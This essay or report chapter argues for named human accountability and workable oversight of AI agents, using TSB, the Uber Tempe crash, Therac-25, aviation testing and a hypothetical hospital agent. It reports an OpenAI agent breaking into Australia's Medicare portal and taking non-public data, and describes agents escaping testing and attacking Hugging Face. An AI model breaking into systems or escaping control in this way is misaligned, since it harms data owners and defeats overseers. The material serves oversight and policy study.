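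TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, all 550 branches had problems, and some faults continued for months. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was accountable for the bank's technology. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the move would cause "operational instability".

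The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains what Abarca did wrong. TSB's main supplier, SABIS, belonged to the same group as the bank, and Abarca had run its Spanish company before he joined TSB. About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and the letter relied partly on assurances, with caveats, from SABIS's own suppliers. Abarca didn't check whether SABIS had examined those assurances critically, but he attested that TSB could rely on the letter. The board didn't receive the letter. He had also failed to make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller moves went badly.

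The regulator fined Abarca £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. It showed that getting proper assurance from the supplier was his job and that he hadn't done it. It did not need to show that he had foreseen the errors in configuration, capacity and code that caused the breakdown. He was not reckless, and he had been instrumental in postponing the move from the previous November. He intended to wait until the system was ready, but he lacked a good way to tell whether it was.

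A hospital director who approved an AI agent because of a confident letter from its supplier would be in much the same position. She would not need to understand neural networks to ask which tests were unfinished and whether the supplier had checked what the model's developer told it.

### Roles for the hospital agent

The hospital could assign five tasks before the agent edits its first record.

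| Task | Named person | Power the person needs | What the person must be able to show afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve release | Medical director | To refuse or postpone, whatever the contract says about dates | The evidence she read, including the limits of the assessor's report |
| Own containment | Head of information security | To remove any permission, including the supplier's remote access | A complete history of permissions and the latest attack tests |
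| Stop the agent | Pharmacist on duty | To switch the agent off without asking anyone | When the alert arrived and what she did |
| Accept residual risk | Hospital chief executive | To pay for further controls or cancel the project | A signed statement of the remaining risk and a date for reviewing it |
| Report incidents | Patient safety manager | To contact regulators, patients and other hospitals without approval from management | When she learned of the incident and when she told each of them |

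Each person also needs a named deputy, because agents keep working while people are on leave. The hospital should have one person approve the release and another accept the remaining risk. A medical director who has promised the wards a new system by March will be tempted in February to decide that the risk is acceptable, so she should have to persuade someone else. If the chief executive overrules that person's objection, the record should name the chief executive.

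The supplier and the frontier developer need the same five roles for their own work. The hospital's security chief can close a permission, but only the developer can retrain the model or change the developer's internal testing. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers already have to coordinate this way. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's rule, a company that identifies a hazard must notify any organization that contributes to the safety of its products or services and could help address the hazard.

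A five-person supplier can't appoint five executives, and one founder might reasonably hold most of the roles. Similarly, some of the aviation rule's requirements don't apply to businesses in which a single pilot does everything. The supplier should still write down who covers when the founder is unavailable.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal agent without the safeguards its public models usually have and asked it to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and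 text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 1 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, and the breach does not come up | 74 |
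| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff first see the email | 84 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| October 6 | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The report of Altman's meeting comes from Guardian Australia, via Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, and doesn't establish whether he knew about the breach at the time.

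Naming someone to stop the agent would not have helped much in June. The break-in happened late in the morning, San Francisco time, when many staff were presumably at work, but nobody could stop the agent without knowing it was misbehaving. OpenAI found the breach only by searching its old records. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on that search, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It has since added live monitoring with an alarm. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said this had allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

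The person who approves releases would not have been involved either, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. A developer therefore has to name someone to approve risky internal runs. The person responsible for containment should have had to justify giving an agent with few safeguards a way to reach government websites, and someone senior should have had to accept the remaining risk.

A named person would have made the clearest difference between August 12 and September 10. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. Kwon said staff had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also told the hearing that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. His account may be accurate and the mistake sincere, but it doesn't identify who decided to wait. A named incident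 reporter with a deadline of, say, three days would have had to send whatever OpenAI knew by then. Kwon now agrees that notifying people with partial information is better, and he said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

The recipient needs a named contact too. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings* reports that every Australian government agency had to appoint a chief AI officer by July 2026. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* gives contact details for an official accountable for the agency's own use of AI. Neither appointment ensured that an outsider with urgent news would know whom to call.

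Kwon apologized and answered questions in public at the hearing, which is a real form of accountability, but OpenAI decided who would appear. Altman declined, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). When a member of parliament asked whether staff had used AI to write the notification, Kwon said he didn't think so and offered to check. According to Antena 3, staff had used it for parts of the email, though people checked the final version. This detail is minor, but it shows why a committee would want to question the person who handled the incident as well as a senior colleague who had to find out about it.

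### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices. The state alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California claims that OpenAI should have expected an escape of some kind and guarded against it, whether or not it could have predicted which company its agents would attack. This answers Matthias in the same way as the regulators' reasoning in the TSB case.

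According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint also says OpenAI reported to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not necessarily cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he says that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem since the attack, citing its technical reports, the independent reports it published and its stronger safeguards. Other developers have had similar incidents, but if the whole industry ran risky tests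 without adequate containment, that would make an escape easier to foresee, and a court may well care more about what OpenAI knew than about what its competitors did.

The named defendants are two OpenAI organizations. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants whom the state could identify later, so it may still add individuals. Florida named Altman personally in an earlier suit about ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

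California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named organizations, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations very differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. Such an order would be easier to enforce if the court required OpenAI to name the person responsible for each change.

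### Does personal accountability change conduct?

The official reviews of the Senior Managers Regime are encouraging, but they are not very strong evidence. The Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator of British banks, reviewed the regime in 2019 and found that senior managers generally understood what they were accountable for, but that some firms couldn't explain what misconduct would look like in their own business. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's evaluation of December 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behavior.

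Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working, and the survey did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. But it does suggest that managers spent more time establishing who was responsible for what, which has some value even if they did it mainly to protect themselves.

The chance of punishment may also have been too small to change much. The law firm Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, but regulators have publicly fined only a few. According to Scottish Financial News' *Former TSB CIO fined £81,620 for mismanagement of IT migration*, TSB itself paid £48.65 million over the failed move. That is about 600 times Abarca's fine, but a fine of that size may still worry an individual more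 than TSB's would worry a bank, and the public finding against Abarca probably harmed his career more than the fine did.

Better evidence comes from *For Richer, for Poorer*, in which Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied New England bankers between 1867 and 1880. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Bankers who married later therefore had less to lose if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that began in 1873.

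The comparison suggests that people take fewer risks with an institution when they would personally lose from its failure. It can't show how large a penalty an AI executive would need to face, or whether being named without a financial stake has any effect. Bankers could also see their losses in money, while an AI executive may not know how much risk a decision adds. Naming people could also help without the fear of a penalty, because someone who knows that containment is her job will probably check it more often than someone who assumes another team is doing so.

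### Scapegoats and silence

Critics object that companies will name people who are easy to sacrifice. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, American prosecutors put only one person on trial, Mark Forkner, who had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft. They accused him of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Blame also tends to fall on whoever was nearest the controls, as with the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash of 2018.

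Matching duties to power partly protects against blaming the wrong person. If the law says that the accountable executive must control the budget, a company can't give the title to a middle manager. Putting decisions in writing also helps, because a security chief who asked for an isolated test network can then show who refused to pay for it. Neither measure would have stopped prosecutors from choosing the wrong defendant, but a clear record would have made it easier to choose a better one.

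People may also hide mistakes if admitting them could end their careers, and this silence can be deadly. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached those at TWA.

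The FAA set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their certificates. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing the information. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine the pilot or suspend the certificate, though it may still record the violation.

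Denmark provides some evidence that people report more problems when they are protected. In 2001 it made reports of aviation incidents confidential and mostly protected the people who filed them from punishment. Danish air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed more than 900 in the first year under the new law. The increase came from controllers reporting problems they used to keep quiet about.

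This kind of protection is part of what aviation calls a *just culture*. EU law defines it as a culture that doesn't punish people for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts. The Federal Aviation Administration's rule similarly requires companies to let employees report hazards confidentially and without fear of reprisal, and to define unacceptable behavior and when it leads to discipline. Companies that design and build aircraft must also send the agency a summary of the confidential reports every six months, so executives can't easily hide the reports.

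The protection has limits. NASA's program doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and a company's promise not to punish an employee doesn't bind a prosecutor. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of an air traffic control company over a mid-air collision that had killed 71 people. Someone who reports a near miss is therefore much safer from punishment than someone involved in a disaster, which gives people a reason to report early.

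An AI developer could apply the same distinction. An engineer who accidentally left a test network connected to the internet and reported it that afternoon should be safe from punishment, but one who switched off a monitor to meet a deadline should not. Reports would have to go to an outside body with no power to fine anyone. Apollo's duty to tell OpenAI when an unapproved employee wants to talk works against such reporting.

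Companies can also stay silent about failures. California's complaint relies heavily on incidents that OpenAI disclosed itself, and a developer that searched its records less thoroughly would have had fewer to disclose. A legislature could reduce the incentive to search less by requiring developers to search, and by punishing late or missing reports more severely than prompt ones. It could also limit the use of a prompt report as evidence for penalties while still letting victims claim compensation. Under such rules, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to contact Services Australia in August.

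## What must a human in command be able to know and do?

The pharmacist on duty is allowed to switch off the hospital agent without asking anyone. That permission is of little use if the alert reaches her an hour late or while she is covering three wards. Real command depends on five conditions.

| Condition | What the pharmacist needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A switch that stops the agent, and no penalty for using it in good faith | She watches wrong doses go in while she waits for the supplier to answer the phone |
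| Information | Prompt, accurate notice of what the agent is changing and why | She learns about the fault from a patient's family |
| Time | Long enough to understand an alert and act on it | The patient takes the dose while she is still reading |
| Competence | The knowledge to tell a wrong edit from an unusual one | She approves a plausible mistake or blocks a correct treatment |
| Manageable workload | Few enough alerts and other duties to let her concentrate | She clicks through 300 edits to finish her shift |

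If any of these is missing, the hospital can still tell the family who was in charge, but that person could not have prevented the harm. Investigators can easily overlook this because the log will show that the pharmacist had a switch and didn't press it, but not that a manager cut a post six months earlier.

Boeing wrongly assumed that 737 MAX pilots would have the time and information to respond to a fault within about four seconds. OpenAI's staff also lacked information when the company's agent broke into the Medicare portal.

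### Why people supervise machines badly

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this job is harder than it looks. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where automatic controls run the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually includes the emergencies.

An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand gradually loses the skill to do so. But when she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. She also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

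Watching for rare faults is hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect the faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

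Another of her ironies is especially relevant to AI. A company installs a machine because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. That person cannot repeat the machine's work in real time, so can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

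*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence, including by assuming that nothing is wrong when the aid gives no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the effect in an experiment published in 1999. Students in a simple flight simulator had to respond to events shown on their gauges. Some had an automatic aid that usually alerted them to these events but occasionally missed one. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the bad advice about two-thirds of the time.

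The effect could be smaller on a ward, where the people checking are pharmacists rather than students in a simulator. The ward might also be safer overall if the agent made far fewer mistakes than people do. But even if the hospital has measured what share of wrong doses its pharmacists catch when they work alone, it can't assume that they will catch the same share when they check an agent.

Skills can fade quickly too. In a 2025 paper, Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they started using AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop. A hospital that plans to return to manual work when its agent fails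 should still have its staff practice that work.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The following sequence comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

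| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and never predicted that she would cross the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would continue along the next lane | Kept looking down |
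| 1.5 | Returned to "other", and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency, and held back from braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Had not yet taken over |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It therefore could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

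Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system didn't alert the driver when the delay began. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system was designed to slow the car gently, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe. Uber relied on the driver to handle such emergencies.

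The Volvo's own emergency braking was off, because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not handle commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez had spent 34% of the trip's driving time looking down toward the console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Records showed that her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that phone was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

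The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed, and called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

Uber had a camera pointed at its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance.

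About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee from each car. This let the company test more cars but left one person to both watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. General Motors' Cruise used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division.

### Who took the blame

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so the attorney for another Arizona county decided whether to charge the company. In a short letter that didn't explain her reasoning, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the case (Polk, 2019).

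*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car alone and that a crash had been a matter of time.

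*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had only limited control over it. Blaming her protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

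Elish's account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a clearer example. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank. Operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on false information that resulted from the plant's design.

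Vasquez is a weaker example of the idea. She had a clear view of the road and the authority and time to brake. Watching a show on that job would have been a serious failure, and it is fair to hold her partly responsible. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and failed to check whether she was doing it. Convicting only her does not protect pedestrians from other drivers who get bored doing the same job.

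Uber's own changes were more useful because they didn't depend on finding a driver whose attention never lapses. It put a second person back in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and limited tests to 25 mph. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

The largest review of the early evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

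The losses were in decision-making tasks, which include most approvals. Human-AI combinations did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance. One likely explanation is that the weaker partner cannot reliably tell when the stronger one is wrong.

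That comparison sets a high standard, and the combinations still did better on average than people working alone. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before most current AI agents existed. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that the studies varied widely and that researchers may have published some kinds of results more readily than others.

The more recent MASAI trial shows how much the division of work matters. It assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the usual method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI scored each scan for risk, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Results published in 2025 showed that the AI method found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. In January 2026, the researchers reported that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed cancer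 between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. This met the trial's goal of showing that the new method was no worse.

A radiologist still read every scan in the trial, and the AI mainly selected which scans got a second reading. The result comes from one country's screening program, where experienced readers did a narrow task, so it doesn't show that people can supervise a general-purpose agent equally well.

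There is less evidence about agents, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the requests for permission it showed them. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether nearly all the requests were harmless or users had stopped reading them. To find out, a company would have to insert some requests that users ought to refuse.

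In a separate analysis that year, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but it works only if they notice the trouble before the agent does something irreversible.

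People may also misjudge how much an AI tool is helping them. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved since, so they may no longer slow programmers down. The programmers' misjudgment is still a reason for a hospital to test its supervision instead of asking staff how well it works.

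### How many reviewers would 30,000 agents need?

Anthropic has reportedly had about 30,000 agents running at once. The number of people needed to review the work of so many agents is:

reviewers = agents × actions per hour × share reviewed × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

If each agent takes 20 actions an hour that could matter, the agents together take 600,000. If a person needs 30 seconds to understand each action, reviewing them all would keep 5,000 people busy without a pause. People can't concentrate on such work continuously, so the last column assumes that each reviewer spends half of every hour on it.

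| Actions reviewed | Time for each | Reviewers with no pauses | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 seconds | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| All | 3 seconds | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 30 seconds | 50 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 minutes | 50 | 100 |

Keeping 10,000 people on duty day and night would require 42,000 employees working 40 hours a week, more than the number of agents. Twenty actions an hour is a low estimate for software that can act several times a minute. At ten actions a minute, the first row would need 300,000 reviewers on duty.

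A company could cut the review time to three seconds, but nobody can judge much in that time. The last row is more promising. If an automatic monitor flags one action in 1,000, a hundred reviewers can spend five minutes on each flagged action. Some reviewers should still read a random sample of the actions the monitor passed, because hiring more people to check flagged actions won't reveal what the monitor misses.

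The hospital has a much smaller problem. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 edits a day take almost 17 hours to review, so about four pharmacists would each spend half of an eight-hour shift on it. The hospital could staff this for the first few months. But if the supplier's figure of one error in 100,000 is right, the pharmacists will review about 100,000 correct edits for every wrong one, and they may well have stopped checking properly by the time an error appears.

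Planted errors can help keep pharmacists alert, just as airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a machine's failures would make operators distrust it. The hospital should therefore tell pharmacists that some errors are tests, and reveal each planted error as soon as they have responded.

### What to approve and what to limit in advance

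A person can usefully approve a decision if it comes up rarely, can wait, and comes with enough evidence for her to judge it. The case for individual approval is strongest when a mistake would be serious or permanent. Decisions that are too fast or too numerous need limits that a person sets beforehand and the system enforces automatically. For the hospital agent, the division might look like this:

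| Decision | How a person controls it |
|---|---|
| Give the agent access to another system | The head of information security approves each request |
| Delete a medication record | A pharmacist approves each deletion |
| Make a large change to the dose of a high-risk drug | A pharmacist approves each change with the letter in front of her |
| Make a routine dose change | Pharmacists set the permitted drugs, the largest change and the most edits per hour, then check a sample |
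| Respond to a sudden burst of edits | The hospital chooses an automatic response in advance |

The limits have to cover totals as well as single actions, since a thousand small changes can do more harm than one large one. They also have to be technical barriers, because clearer instructions made Astra's attacks much rarer in AISI's tests but didn't end them.

Setting limits gives a person less control over each case, and the limits can't cover everything, but it is more honest than asking someone to approve actions she has no time to understand. Bainbridge thought failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Developers of AI agents should apply the same rule.

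### What the EU and the US Defense Department require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 adds duties for organizations that use these systems, such as hospitals. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

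The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every attack, although people often think it does.

| Condition | EU AI Act | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Overseers can reject or reverse a result and stop the system | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
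| Information | Overseers can understand the system's limits, spot anomalies and interpret its results | Controls are understandable and show the system's status |
| Time | No minimum | The weapon must finish within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input |
| Competence | Users of the system must assign trained, competent people, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias | Operators and commanders must receive training |
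| Workload | Users must give overseers "necessary support", but there is no limit on how much one person oversees | No limit on how many weapons one person supervises |

Both are strongest on authority and information, which designers can build into a product. The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness alone may not help much. Vasquez stopped watching the road even though her training had covered the system's limitations. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check is much less useful if the second person knows what the first decided.

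The directive relies more on limits set in advance. A commander can realistically consider whether to use a weapon restricted to one area for 20 minutes. Senior officials must also approve most such weapons before development and again before use. But "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and limiting how long a weapon may act doesn't guarantee anyone enough time to stop it.

Neither text would stop a hospital from giving one pharmacist 40 AI agents to watch. The hospital can set its own limits on workload and response time, and test those limits by planting errors at three in the morning, when the ward has the fewest staff.

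## What would a demonstration of safe failure look like?

Planting errors on the night shift shows whether the pharmacist notices them. The hospital also needs to know what happens when she presses the switch, and what happens if it is broken. Aircraft manufacturers have answered such questions for decades by deliberately causing faults and judging the results against pass criteria regulators set beforehand.

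### Stopping and carrying on

A *fail-safe* system responds to a fault by entering a safe state, usually by stopping. If an elevator starts to fall, brakes grip its rails and hold it still. An aircraft can't safely stop in flight, so its essential systems have to be *fail-operational*, meaning they keep working after a fault. A twin-engine airliner must be able to continue its takeoff even if one engine fails at the worst moment.

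The hospital agent can be fail-safe because pharmacists can update doses by hand, although more slowly. The medication record it edits has to be fail-operational because nurses need to read it at all hours. The agent could stop being fail-safe without anyone deciding that it should and without any change to its software. If the hospital cuts pharmacists' posts because the agent does most of their work, there may be nobody left to take over when it stops.

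### How aircraft manufacturers break things on purpose

Three of the best-known tests in American aircraft certification have simple pass criteria.

| Test | What the manufacturer does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Blade-off | Breaks off a fan blade, usually with a small explosive charge, while the engine runs at its highest permitted speed | The engine contains the damage, does not catch fire and stays on its mounts for at least 15 seconds, unless it shuts itself down sooner |
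| Evacuation | Fills the aircraft with volunteers, darkens it and makes half the exits unusable | Everyone, including the crew, is on the ground within 90 seconds |
| Wing load | Bends the wings until they carry 150% of the highest load expected in service | The structure holds for at least three seconds |

The blade-off test shows what happens when a blade breaks, and engineers estimate separately how often that will happen. Separating the two questions is useful for AI because people can study the consequences of a rare failure without waiting for it to occur.

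The rules for the evacuation test are meant to keep anyone from passing it by rehearsing. The volunteers can't have practiced recently, at least 35% must be over 50, and bags and blankets litter the aisles. The crew don't know in advance which exits will work. In a 2006 test, 873 people left an Airbus A380 in 78 seconds, and one of them broke a leg.

It must also be possible to fail a test like this. The A380's wing broke that same year at slightly less than the required 150%. Airbus strengthened the wing and used calculations, instead of breaking a second one, to convince regulators that it would hold.

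Passing a test doesn't prove a system safe against every version of a fault. In 2018 a fan blade broke on a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 whose engine model had passed its blade-off test. The blade didn't go through the casing, but the impact broke up the engine's outer cover. A piece of the cover hit a window, and a passenger died. Investigators found that the blade had struck the casing at a point critical to the cover's strength. Real evacuations are also messier than evacuation tests. When a Japan Airlines A350 burned on a Tokyo runway in January 2024, all 379 people on board escaped, but it took more than ten minutes.

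### One fault must not hurt the patient

IEC 60601-1, the main international safety standard for electrical medical equipment, applies a similar idea to smaller faults. A device must be *single-fault safe*, meaning its risk stays acceptable when any one protection fails or any one abnormal condition occurs. When nothing has failed, equipment with a part that touches the heart may leak no more than 10 microamperes of current into the patient. A tester then disconnects a protective wire, such as the earth, and measures again, this time with a limit of 50 microamperes.

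The standard counts a fault and its inevitable consequences as one fault. It also matters whether anyone would notice the first fault before a second one occurs. Aviation regulators worry about hidden failures of this kind.

Software is harder to fit into this scheme because testers can't simulate a programming mistake by disconnecting a part and measuring the result. IEC 62304, the related standard for medical software, therefore requires manufacturers, when they rate how dangerous the software is, to assume a 100% probability that it will fail. A manufacturer that wants a lower rating has to add a protection outside the software.

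### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows why a protection has to be outside the software. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. If the target was not in place, the full beam would hit the patient.

AECL's earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented this. For the Therac-25, the company removed many of them and relied on software to check the settings. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and, without apparent justification, put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

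In March 1986 an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds. The screen showed the correction, but part of the software had not registered it. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, and reported that it had given too small a dose. She resumed the treatment. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads and received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000. The same thing happened to another patient at the clinic three weeks later.

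AECL told clinics to disable the key operators used to make corrections. In January 1987 a different programming error led to the overdose of a patient in Washington State, who died three months later. There were six known overdoses in all, and at least three patients died from their injuries.

After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago found that the Therac-20's software contained the same mistake as the Therac-25's. On the Therac-20, the mistake only blew fuses, because interlocks cut off the beam. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard account of the accidents in 1993, warned against fixing each bug as if it were the cause of the accidents. AECL eventually added independent hardware protections to the Therac-25.

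An AI agent that checks its own permissions has the same weakness as the Therac-25. If a second copy of the model checks them, the same mistake can still get past both. An access control that runs on a separate machine and has no access to the agent's reasoning is much closer to an interlock.

### When stopping does the damage

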